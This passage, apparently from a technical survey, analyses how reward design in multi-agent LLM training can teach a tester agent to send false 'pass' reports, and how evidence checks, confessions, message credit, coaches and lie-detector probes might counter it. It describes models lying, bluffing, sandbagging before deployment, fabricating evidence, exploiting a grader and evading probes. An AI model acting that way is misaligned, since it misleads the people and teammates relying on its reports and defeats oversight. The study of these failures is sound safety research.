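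All these thresholds compare average rewards. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, which weakens rare, heavy penalties. In a group of eight attempts, none can score more than √7 (about 2.65) standard deviations below the mean. Suppose four attempts are false "pass" reports, each with a reward of 0.7 before any penalty, and four are honest "fail" reports, each with a reward of 0.4. If $p$ = 0.1, the checker misses all four lies in 66% of such groups, and each lie then has an advantage of +1. In another 29%, it catches exactly one. Even under an enormous penalty, that lie has an advantage of only −2.65, while the other three lies have about +0.38 each. Averaged over all outcomes, the update still reinforces lying, so no value of λ is large enough for such groups. A trainer in this position should leave out the division or find a better checker.

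### Who pays

The calculation assumes that the tester receives the whole penalty. If the trainer instead averages the penalty over a team of four agents, each agent loses λ/4 when the checker catches the tester, and the tester's incentive to be honest is a quarter as strong. With no false alarms, λ must then exceed 1.71 at $p$ = 0.7 and 12 at $p$ = 0.1.

A trainer can also subtract the full λ from the shared reward. Every agent, including the sender, then loses λ, so the original thresholds hold. But each agent's reward now also varies with its teammates' charges. If λ is 3 and each of four agents independently has a 10% chance of a charge, the standard deviation is 0.9 for an agent's own charge and 1.8 for the team's total. When these charges are the main source of noise, training needs about four times as many attempts to measure the effect of one agent's lie equally well. Meanwhile, the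 update discourages honest messages that happened to share an attempt with a lie. Averaging has the same ratio of noise to signal, because the average is the total divided by four.

Sharing the penalty may still be useful. If the coordinator is penalized when the tester lies, it has a reason to ask for the log. But if the checker sees only what the agents write, the coordinator also has a reason to help hide the lie. Penalizing only the sender creates neither incentive and is the better default when the training code records who wrote each message.

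### A team trained with an evidence check

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained teams with such a term. The agents, all copies of one model, had to choose the option with the highest total in a table of ratings (−1, 0 or +1), but each saw only part of the table. A sender earned a reward for reporting a rating that made the correct option look more probable to its teammates.

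On its own, this reward would encourage agents to make up ratings, since a made-up rating can happen to point to the right option. Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded a rating only if it was correct and the sender had seen it in its own briefing or in a teammate's report. A lucky guess earned nothing, and neither did accurately repeating someone else's error. They also penalized fabricated statements. They never penalized a supported rating, even if it temporarily made the best option look worse, so agents had no reason to hold back bad news. The update applied each reward or penalty only to the words of the statement concerned, not to the whole message.

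If a coordinator passes on the tester's false "pass" in good faith, an evidence check can charge the tester and leave the coordinator alone.

Chen and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. All three improved on seven collaboration tasks absent from training, and their summed scores were higher than those of models trained in the same environment on the final outcome alone. They also disclosed more of their private evidence. The comparison covers the whole set of rewards, including ones for asking questions and using the answers, so it does not isolate the effect of penalising fabrication. The conditions were also favourable, because the program held the full table and the team's task gave no agent a reason to mislead another. The experiment shows that a team can learn to collaborate well under an evidence check, but not that the check can overcome a temptation like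 the tester's.

### What happens when trainers penalise deception

The main experiments in settings where deception can be advantageous train a single sender against a fixed listener. In the house-showing task, Abdulhai and colleagues trained the seller to reduce belief misalignment, the average increase in the buyer's error about the house. They used PPO and KTO, a method that learns from individual outputs marked as good or bad. The seller received its score only after the conversation ended.

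| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 8 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO on task reward alone | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO on both goals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO on deception alone | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The main result is that PPO reduced deception by 77.6% relative to the instruction-tuned model, but the trained seller also did worse at its task. Its task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40, a loss of about a quarter, although the researchers describe the reduction in deception as coming "without significant sacrifice to task performance". The standard deviations are large, at 0.21 and 0.26, but they appear to describe variation between dialogues. If so, the gap would be almost four standard errors even with only 100 test dialogues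 per model, and the researchers had about 2,400 held-out dialogue pairs.

The training procedure, rather than honesty, may have lowered the seller's score, since the seller trained with KTO on task reward alone also scored 0.40, well below the untrained model. Some loss would also be expected, because an honest seller gives up the visits that deception would have won. When the tester becomes honest, its measured reward falls from 0.7 to 0.4, but whoever relies on the build is better off.

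Filtered supervised training seems to offer the best trade-off in the table. It kept the task reward at 0.52 and beat KTO on both goals in both columns. PPO is preferable only if a designer values a 0.14 reduction in misalignment more than 0.12 of task reward. Instructing models to be truthful was unreliable. It lowered misalignment from 0.40 to 0.33 in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model but raised it from 0.68 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

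The 77.6% also doesn't measure a fall in the number of lies. If the rescaling was linear, both sellers left buyers better informed on average, and the trained seller more so. The researchers tested the models on the measure they had used as the reward, so they would not have detected a seller that had learned to offset a serious false impression with minor corrections. Human ratings of the trained seller would have been an independent check, but the published comparison includes none.

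*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* tested whether training could change how often a customer-service agent lies about what a customer is owed. The researchers trained small add-on weights for Llama-3.1-8B. In one set of runs, they favoured dialogues in which the customer got what they were owed, which a program read directly from the simulated system. In another, they favoured dialogues that an AI judge, GPT-5.1, had marked as free of lies. The supervised method sampled several dialogues and trained on the best.

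| Dialogues favoured | Method | Lie rate before | Lie rate after | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owed outcome delivered | Supervised | 51% | 40% | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| Owed outcome delivered | DPO | 51% | 45% | −5 (−14 to +2) |
| Owed outcome delivered | GRPO, 50 steps | 51% | 49% | −2 (−10 to +6) |
| No lie, according to the judge | Supervised | 47% | 45% | −2 (−11 to +6) |
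| No lie, according to the judge | DPO | 47% | 46% | −1 (−10 to +7) |

Only supervised training on the right outcome clearly reduced lying, although its reward did not depend on what the agent said. In one published pair of dialogues, the original model invents a store-credit rule to avoid refunding a customer's card, while the trained model issues the refund and so has nothing to lie about. Selecting directly for honest dialogues had no clear effect, possibly because the judge had already marked 70% of the original model's dialogues as honest, so the selected examples differed little from its normal behaviour.

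After supervised training on the judge's labels, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 77% when the trainers favoured lying and to 76% when they favoured honesty. A lie succeeds if the customer does not detect it and, in most of the benchmark's domains, if it also keeps the owed outcome from the customer. Since the rise was almost the same in both cases, the researchers attribute it to training on these dialogues, not to the goal of the reward. The estimate is rough because it comes from conversations in which the agent was told to be accurate, where lies are normally rare. The intervals for the increase run from about 11 to more than 60 points. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge an honesty term by the frequency of lies alone. GPT-5.1 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the agent may also have adapted to that judge.

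A model may also be honest only because it expects to be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) instilled opposing beliefs about the grader in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. In a coding task that tempted the model to break promises, a late version broke them in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task. An early version's behaviour depended much less on what it believed about the grader. An honesty term could therefore produce a tester that reports truthfully while its reports are being graded and stops when it infers that they aren't.

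### When the reward teaches bluffing

A tester can prove that a program has a bug by giving an input on which it fails, but no set of passed tests proves that a program is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied rewards that give $b$ for an unproved "correct" and $r$ for a "buggy" verdict with a counterexample that a checker accepts. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" always earns $b$. An honest attempt at a counterexample earns $r$ with probability $s$, the share of the model's counterexamples that work, and otherwise earns nothing.

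Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ answers in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts. The average reward is $(kb + (n-k)sr)/n$, so the expected advantage of a bluff is

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - sr).$$

An honest attempt has an expected advantage of $\frac{k}{n}(sr - b)$. Training on any mixed group therefore encourages bluffing if $sr/b$ is below 1 and honesty if it is above 1. Like Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the derivation omits division by the standard deviation, because this division moves the threshold.

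They tested the prediction in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code checking and school mathematics, with single models of about 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. No run with a starting ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as honest verdicts in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. In the collapsed runs on the simpler logic puzzles, a probe of the model's activations could still separate the two kinds of puzzle, so the model was bluffing rather than failing to tell them apart.

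Below the threshold, bluffs begin to replace honest attempts, but the checker rewards only attempts that work, so the remaining honest attempts improve. Honesty recovers if $s$ rises enough before honest attempts disappear. At a ratio of 0.95 on the simpler puzzles, four runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest before rising to between 68% and 85%. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but improvement brought no extra reward, and honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs.

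Honesty can dip even above the threshold. Learning to label correct programs "correct" also makes the model more likely to label buggy ones "correct." Early in training, this effect can outweigh the incentive to look for bugs. A trainer who stopped a run during the dip could wrongly conclude that the honesty reward had failed.

Making the reward for proven honest verdicts too large causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models became good at reporting bugs but recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well on correct programs as they had before training. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward for proven honest verdicts and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, three runs on this schedule stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where runs without the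 large initial reward had fallen to between 4% and 15%.

The mathematics experiment applied the same rule to penalties for false statements. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −λ. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so the predicted limit for λ was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the limit, but at about 9 it learned to answer "I don't know" to almost every question.

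The tester earns 0.7 for an unproved "pass" and 0.4 for an honest "fail", so it should learn to bluff. A bonus for a "fail" report with a reproducible failing test could reverse this. If the checker can confirm 60% of such reports, the bonus must exceed 0.5 to make up the 0.3 difference on average. The result came from single models whose answers went to a grader, so applying it to a team, where another agent acts on the report, is an inference.

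### Paying for a separate honest report

The penalty has to be large because the tester's single reward depends on both the team's result and the honesty of its message. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) separates the two. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its main answer, it receives a further instruction to write a confession, which is a report of what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties. A judge scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model can admit to cheating without losing the reward it gained by cheating.

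With this separation, an honest confession only has to earn more reward than a dishonest one. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking successfully, so faking earns more. Even if the confession judge is just as easy to fool and accepts a false denial half the time, an honest confession earns more if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time. This is likely, because the model can point to exactly what it did. For the tester, the 0.3 gained from the false "pass" no longer enters the comparison.

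One experiment supports this argument. OpenAI trained a model's main answers and its confessions against the same weak judge, which counted words badly. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever its true length, and the judge's verdicts on the main answers became less accurate. The confessions became more accurate, until they covered nearly every failure. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI describes this as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher.

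The argument is weaker for a false denial. A judge can easily check an admission that names the fault, but it may have to examine the whole answer to reject "nothing went wrong", which it could not do reliably in the first place. If a model learns which denials the judge accepts 95% of the time, and true admissions pass only 90% of the time, lying in the confession earns more reward. Confessions may also state the facts but leave out the motive. In a test where the model expected to be kept from deployment if it scored above 50%, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say why. Barak and colleagues report that confession training appeared to worsen results on this test, although it improved most others.

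Confessions reveal misconduct but don't prevent it, and OpenAI tested them only on single models. In a team, the tester could still send the false "pass", and the confession would help only if someone read it before submitting the build. If the coordinator read it first, the lie would no longer benefit the tester, but the confession would then influence the team reward. Trainers would have to avoid using that reward to train the confession. Even then, the same weights would produce the tester's message and its confession, so training on one could affect the other.

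*Split Personality Training* (2026) partly avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model does its main task. Training the reporter therefore cannot change the model's behaviour on that task. Further team training would still change the main model's weights, which the reporter also uses, so trainers would have to retest the reporter after each round.

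## Scoring individual messages

Message-level supervision gives each message its own score instead of the uniform advantage used in plain team training. The score can measure how much the message helped the team or how honest it was, and these two measures often differ.

Suppose the tester knows that a build fails. Its report affects the team reward only if the coordinator reads it before deciding whether to submit.

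| Tester's message | Coordinator reads it | Effect on the average team reward | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two tests fail." | Before deciding | 0.3 lower than with "All tests pass" | Yes |
| "All tests pass." | Before deciding | 0.3 higher than with "Two tests fail" | No |
| "Two tests fail." | After submitting | None | Yes |
| "All tests pass." | After submitting | None | No |

Message credit estimates the third column, while an honesty term needs the fourth.

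### Replacing one message and finishing the run again

The most direct way to measure a message's effect is to replace it with another and let the team continue. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called C3 based on this idea. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) catalogues 84 papers and systems up to May 2026. Two of them had any message-level signal, and only C3 estimated what would have happened if a message had been different.

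To score the tester's report, the training program first runs the team once and records everything the agents read. It then returns to the moment before the report and samples several possible reports from the current model, all from the same log and conversation. For each one, the rest of the team finishes the run several times, and the program averages the final rewards. If $\hat{Q}_j$ is this average for report $j$, and each of the $n$ reports has the same number of continuations, the credit for report $j$ is

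$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\hat{Q}_k.$$

The policy update applies this credit to the tokens of report $j$ alone, in place of the uniform advantage.

The estimate is unbiased only if the record holds everything that can influence the rest of the run, including tool results, stored memories and the choice of who speaks next. The program can redraw a random element, such as a dice roll, but this adds noise. An unrecorded influence is more serious. If the coordinator queries a live server whose contents change between continuations, there is no way to determine whether the report or the server changed the result.

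Chen, Sun and colleagues tested the estimates on a two-agent mathematics team, in which one agent writes a plan and the other writes the solution. To get a reference ranking, they continued each alternative message 16 times. C3's rankings, based on four separate continuations, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference. Two independent sets of 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest correlation that could be expected. A critic, a model trained to predict a message's value without running the rest of the team, reached 0.29 after learning from the same runs, and it still did worse than C3 with four times as much training data.

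More accurate credit also produced a better team. Over five training runs per method, C3 scored 82.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same score and 69.3% for one with a learned critic. C3 also generated fewer messages, because it regenerates only the messages after the one it replaces. In this set-up, it wrote 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight complete runs.

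The method becomes less reliable when a message has little influence on the outcome. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the continuations of each team's opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for a two-agent chain, 0.15 for a five-agent chain and 0.01 for a ten-agent chain. Noise roughly doubled from the shortest chain to the longest, but the correlation fell mainly because the real differences between alternatives almost vanished. If a tester's report passes through many agents before anyone acts on it, its credit may be close to random.

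### Accurate credit for a false report

C3 estimates a message's effect on whatever final reward the trainer supplies, which in the build example comes from the faulty grader. If the program compares one false "pass" with one honest "fail", their average rewards are 0.7 and 0.4, so the lie receives a credit of +0.3 and the honest report receives −0.3. These values correctly measure the third column of the table, since the lie does earn the team more.

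Better estimates therefore make the problem worse. Suppose the team earns a reward of 1 in 40% of runs after an honest "fail" and in 70% after a lie, and 0 otherwise. With one continuation of each report, the lie scores higher than the honest report in 42% of comparisons and lower in 12%, and they tie in the rest. With four continuations, the lie scores higher in 71% of comparisons, and with sixteen, in about 94%. Plain team training mixes the same average advantage of 0.3 with variation from everything else the team did, which slows learning. Message credit removes much of that variation, so the tester may learn to lie sooner.

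Replay can still help a trainer who wants honest reports. It measures how much more reward a false message earns than an honest one. An honesty penalty must exceed this gap, which the trainer can track during training instead of guessing. C3 would also work with a slower, more thorough grader, and if that grader caught enough false reports, the same calculation would score honest messages higher.

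### Dividing one score among agents and messages

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the team's score among the agents, then splitting each agent's share among its messages. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides the team's score among the agents. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the team's score when it joins, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. The values add up to the full score, and an agent that lowers the score on average has a negative value.

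For simplicity, this example treats the tester's teammates as one agent. Without a tester, they continue repairing the build and earn 0.4 on average, while the tester alone earns nothing. With a false "pass", the whole team earns 0.7. The tester adds 0 when it joins first and 0.3 when it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.15. An honest "fail" leaves the team at 0.4, which gives the tester a share of 0. The tester therefore still gains by lying, but only half as much, because the other 0.15 goes to its teammates.

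An AI judge then labels each message +1 if it advances the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it, and 0 if it does neither. For an agent with Shapley value $\phi$ and $k$ messages, the reward for message $t$ is

$$r_t = \phi\left(\frac{1}{k} + \gamma\,(s_t - \bar{s})\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the label, $\bar{s}$ is the agent's average label, and $\gamma$ is a setting of at most ½ that controls how far the labels move the reward. If the tester sends the false "pass" (+1) and a greeting (0), and $\gamma$ is ½, the lie receives 0.11 of the 0.15 and the greeting 0.04. The labels measure the direction of a contribution, so a successful lie gets the larger part.

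A failed run has no score to divide, so a judge searches for the earliest message that put the run off course, and the trainer builds a preference pair that ranks a better message above the harmful one. Later attempts at repair can still earn credit. This method could catch some of the 30% of false reports that the grader rejects, provided the judge traces the failure to the tester. Lies that the grader accepts would go through the Shapley division and earn a reward. Yang and colleagues suggest a binary search for the first error, which would save time but could miss the error if a later repair made the run look sound again.

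Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because an exact calculation needs a result for every subset of agents, or 1,024 subsets for a team of ten. Sampling some of the joining orders reduces this. Removing an agent also changes the situation for everyone else. As Chen, Sun and colleagues point out, teammates who read an empty message are in a situation they would never normally encounter, so the comparison includes the value of having any message there. That offset doesn't change the ranking of alternative messages at one point in a run, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

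*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates credit for whole agents. It fits a regression that predicts the team reward from each agent's action, then simulates how later agents would respond to different actions. The simulations need no further calls to the grader, whereas C3 needs one for every continuation. On science questions, COSAC's shortfall from the best achievable reward in training was 17% smaller than the best comparable method's. On Python programming, it was 61% smaller than with a shared score. COSAC still targets the expected team reward, so an accurate fit would credit the tester for making the coordinator more likely to submit.

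### A coach that grades each action

None of these calculations involves comparing a message with its evidence. A strong language model can make that comparison by reading and grading each action. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, call such a model a coach. The coach scores every action from 0 to 10, given the agent's role, input, output and any tool results. It receives the correct answer, if one exists, only when scoring the last agent's final action.

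Tool results help the coach find the source of a failure. In one team, a data engineer prepares files, a modeller trains a predictor and an analyst writes the final submission. If the analyst's program stops because a file is missing, the coach checks whether the engineer ever saved that file and, if not, lowers the engineer's score instead of the analyst's. The coach also caught a fault that produced no error message. An engineer had created new columns after finalizing the list of columns to process, so the new ones would never reach the predictor.

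The gains were substantial, but the evidence is limited. The score of a mathematics team built on a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 49.2% to 66.7% on 30 competition problems. The data science team's success rate rose from 50.0% to 66.7% on six held-out tasks, then fell to 58.3% as training continued. Li, Ren and Yan ran each experiment once. For mathematics, they reported the best checkpoint on each test, which tends to inflate the result.

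The data science team's later decline may show agents adapting to their coach. The coach scored work on regression tasks (predicting a number) 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than work on classification tasks (predicting a category). The team kept its gains on regression to the end of training, but its success on classification fell back to where it started. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents exploited the coach's preference, but they did not test this by correcting the scores and retraining.

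Their coach was not designed to measure honesty. In the mathematics task, it is told to judge how helpful an output is to the system's success. In the data science task, the modeller is told to report its results honestly, but the coach's published scoring guidelines reward working code, saved files and sound methods. A coach with criteria like these could give a false "pass" a high score if it expected the grader to accept the build.

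Each action's advantage, before normalisation and the KL penalty, is the sum of its own score and the scores that follow. Suppose this sum includes teammates' later actions. The coach gives a false "pass" a 3 and the smooth submission after it a 9, but gives an honest "fail" an 8 and the difficult repair after it a 3. The false message then totals 12 and the honest one 11, even though the coach rated the honest message far higher. For an honesty score to affect only the message it describes, the trainer must exclude it from the sums for other messages.

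### Giving the coach the test log

A coach can score honesty separately from usefulness if it has the evidence the tester had. The training program would give the coach the coordinator's question, the tester's message and the log the tester read, then ask for a score for each. If the two were combined into a single mark from 0 to 10, a dishonest message could still score well by being very useful.

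With the log, the coach can tell an honest mistake from a lie when both messages read "All tests pass", and it can see what a true but misleading message leaves out. The program should take the log directly from the testing tool, because a tester that supplies its own copy could shorten or rewrite it.

The trainer can then include the honesty score in the replay calculation. Suppose an honest message scores 1 and a dishonest one 0, and the trainer multiplies the score by a weight of 0.5 before adding it to the average team reward. The false "pass" still gets 0.7, but the honest "fail" now gets 0.9. C3 would assign them credits of −0.2 and +0.2, which reverses the incentive. If the coach scores every message correctly, any weight above 0.3 is enough to favor the honest message. C3 and the coach come from separate experiments, neither of which tested this combination.

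Without the log, the coach can't tell an honest "pass" report from a false one, so it can only estimate how often such reports are true. If 20 of 100 builds fail and the tester lies about half of the failures, it sends 90 "pass" reports, of which 80 are honest, and 10 honest "fail" reports. A well-calibrated coach would therefore score "pass" at 0.89 and "fail" at 1. This shrinks the gap between an honest report and a lie from 1 to 0.11, so the weight must exceed 2.7 to offset the temptation to lie. If the tester lies about only one in a hundred failing builds, the gap is 0.0025 and the weight must exceed 120.

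With such a large weight, the coach would favour "fail" just as strongly when the build works. The tester would then have a reason to invent failures and to make false reports sound more convincing, since the coach can judge only their wording.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) proves a related limit on estimating credit. In the proof, a hidden fact determines which action an agent takes, and every recorded run succeeds. The records are equally consistent with one action raising the chance of success by half compared with the other and with it lowering that chance by half. No method that uses only the recorded text, actions and outcomes can determine which is true. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a coach that never receives the log.

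### Credit for finding out the facts

A tester can also report "pass" without having run the tests, so there is no log to compare. Malenfant used the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game to study this earlier stage, where an agent must give something up to get information that benefits a teammate. Each agent chooses from options with published values. One option is unsafe, and only the agent's teammate can find out which, by making a query that carries a penalty $k$ and forgoing the chance of a local reward. The teammate can then post a warning, and the agents make their final choices. The team succeeds if every agent picks the most valuable safe option. Recording the query, the warning and the decision separately shows at which step a team goes wrong.

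In one experiment, scripted partners ensured that the team succeeded if the agent under study made the query and failed if it did not. Skipping the query earned a local reward of 0.35. Team success was worth 0.5 to each of two agents, or 1 in total, and the agent received a share $\alpha$ of that total. Querying therefore pays for the agent when

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

At a query cost of 0.10, querying benefits the agent only if it receives more than 45% of the team's gain. Below that share, querying still benefits the team but leaves the agent worse off. GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 switched between querying and not querying close to the predicted boundary, with average errors in the share of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030, respectively. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of cases where this was against its private interest, although when asked, it correctly identified which choice gave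 it the higher reward. In its written explanations, it sometimes prioritized protecting the teammate. Whether an agent queries therefore depends on the model as well as on the reward.

Malenfant then optimised the models' prompts with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past attempts and their scores and proposes better instructions. The team success of Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the episodes used for optimisation, the option with the highest published value was always unsafe, and all three optimised prompts used this as a shortcut, telling the model to avoid that option and take the next highest.

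Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this link between value and danger, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one. Muse with its original prompt succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these games, respectively. The shortcut had replaced the ability to find out which option was unsafe. A testing team could learn a similar shortcut if almost every build in training worked, because a tester that always reported "pass" would usually be right.

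Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, rewards a query for the difference it makes. It creates four versions of each two-agent episode that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can succeed in all of them. In each version, the program plays out the episode with the query and again with each local action. The value of the query is

$$\mathrm{VOI} = R(\text{with query}) - \max_a R(\text{without query, local action } a),$$

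where each reward $R$ includes the query's cost. The agent receives the lowest of the four values as credit, and nothing if that value is negative or if it failed to query in any version. Queries that change nothing therefore earn nothing, however frequent they are.

CREDIT first improves the instructions for querying, then those for warning, then those for using a warning, and finally all three together. In the warning stage, the agent must pass on its query result exactly. Its message is therefore checked for truthfulness as well as usefulness, and the truthfulness check is reliable because the program has the query result.

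With CREDIT, Muse queried every time and succeeded in every game under all three arrangements of the unsafe options. Other models improved less. OLMo-7B queried in 99.0% of opportunities but succeeded in only 42.2% of games under the original arrangement, because its agents often failed to pass on or use what they had learned. Claude Opus 4.8 queried every time even in the reversed games, where querying never did better than the best run without it. CREDIT changes a model's instructions but not its weights, so these results don't show how the same credit would work in reinforcement learning.

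The build example also shows that matched versions prevent an agent from succeeding by guesswork but do not correct a reward that favours a lie. With two builds that look alike, one working and one broken, running the tests earns no credit under the strict rule, because an unchecked "pass" does just as well on the working build. CREDIT also counts the team's reward on the version where it does worst. This would favour testing if the grader were reliable, since an unchecked "pass" would earn 0 on the broken build, but with the faulty grader that "pass" still earns more on average than an honest "fail".

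### Rewarding speakers for changing beliefs

Messages also affect what receivers believe, and a trainer can reward that effect directly. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did so in a text version of Among Us, in which crewmates try to identify a hidden imposter and vote it out. Before the discussion and after each message, the program surveys the living crewmates about whom they would vote for. If $B_t$ is the sum of the probabilities they give to the true imposter, the crewmate who has just spoken receives

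$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'},$$

where $t'$ is the time of the previous survey.

This reward encourages messages that lead listeners to the true conclusion, whether or not the evidence in them is true. Suppose two listeners assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 to the true imposter. A crewmate that truthfully says it saw nothing leaves both probabilities unchanged and earns 0. If it invents a sighting that raises them to 0.6 and 0.7, it earns 0.6. The trained crewmates did sometimes make up evidence to win votes against the right player. Sarkar and colleagues warn that this behaviour could be dangerous outside the game, but they leave training for truthfulness to future work.

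The speaking reward may not be the only cause of these lies, since the crewmates also trained on winning and on identifying the imposter. Crewmates trained on all three won about twice as often as those trained on the game's rewards alone, but most of that gain came from learning to identify the imposter and relatively little from adding the speaking reward.

Listeners can also change what a message accomplishes. When all the crewmates trained at once, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which worked only because the imposter did not know the convention. Keeping one crewmate fixed during training prevented this.

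A reward of this kind would favour an honest report from the tester. Suppose the coordinator believes there is a 20% chance that the build fails. An honest "fail" that raises this to 90% earns 0.7, while a false "pass" that lowers it to 5% loses 0.15. The difference of 0.85 outweighs the 0.3 that the lie gains from the grader. But the tester could earn slightly more by inventing a dramatic crash that raises the coordinator's belief to 95%. The trainer would also need to know whether each build works, just as Sarkar and colleagues knew who the imposter was.

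The reward teaches deception when its target is a false belief. Sarkar and colleagues trained imposters with the sign of the reward reversed, and the imposters learned to shift the blame to innocent crewmates. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in One Night Werewolf, where the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. Each model, playing the Minion, chose an innocent player and was rewarded when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. All five models improved with training, although the gain in votes for the chosen target ranged from 2.1% to 28.7%.

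The same study measured the influence of single messages more directly in Avalon, where players vote on who should go on a mission. The other players voted before and after reading the trained agent's message, and the reward depended partly on how many votes moved toward the target decision. After training, the group reached that decision more often with every model. This comparison is a short version of C3's replay. It rewards true and false arguments equally if they move the same votes.

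## Training with a lie detector or probe

An evidence check or a coach judges a message by comparing it with a log or some other record. A lie detector can instead look for signs of deception inside the model that wrote the message, which would help when no record shows what the sender knew. The most common detector of this kind is a linear probe. Probes are simple to build, but they make mistakes that a model trained against them may learn to exploit.

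### How a linear probe works

As a language model reads or writes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes one of these lists, $h$, multiplies each number by a weight, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

To find the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, a developer runs the model over responses known to be honest or deceptive and records the activations. Logistic regression then fits $w$ and $b$ so that deceptive responses score near 1 and honest ones near 0. The model does not change. The developer then chooses a threshold above which a response counts as a lie. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest responses.

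Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a probe in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that reads middle-layer activations at the last token, after the model has processed the whole response. The probe caught about 68% of lies when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of honest responses, and about 91% when it was set to flag 1%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of honest responses.

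A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be honesty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes pick up accidental features of their training data, and that deception varies so much between benchmarks that a single universal probe is hard to build. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues therefore define separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation in agents' reports. They also note that critics warn against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues report in *Telling FIBS* that direct comparisons between probes and detectors that read only the text have given mixed results.

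### Labelling examples or charging the agent

Before reinforcement learning begins, a trainer can use a probe to decide which responses need careful review. Cheap reviewers handle most responses, and experts review those the probe flags. The trainer uses the resulting preferences to train a separate reward model, which predicts how reviewers would rate a response. This model scores the agent's output during reinforcement learning. In the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy stresses that the probe affects the agent only through the preference data and is not part of the reward function.

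The other option is to run the probe on every message the agent writes during training and subtract a penalty from its reward. This is the detector penalty $D_i$ in the general training objective.

A direct penalty optimizes the agent against the probe more strongly than the labelling scheme does, because the probe itself scores each new message. If the tester tries eight ways of reporting a false "pass" and the probe misses two, the next update makes those two more likely. If the penalty rises smoothly with the probe's score, even a lie that the probe catches earns more reward when its score is slightly lower. In the labelling scheme, the agent's reward comes from a reward model that learned to approximate the probe from a fixed set of examples. If the probe missed few lies in that set, the reward model may never learn what those lies had in common.

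If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, a direct penalty can also lead to updates that change those activations without changing the words. To prevent this, the trainer can run the finished message through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe there. The agent can then lower its score only by writing a different message.

### An experiment with 65,000 pairs of replies

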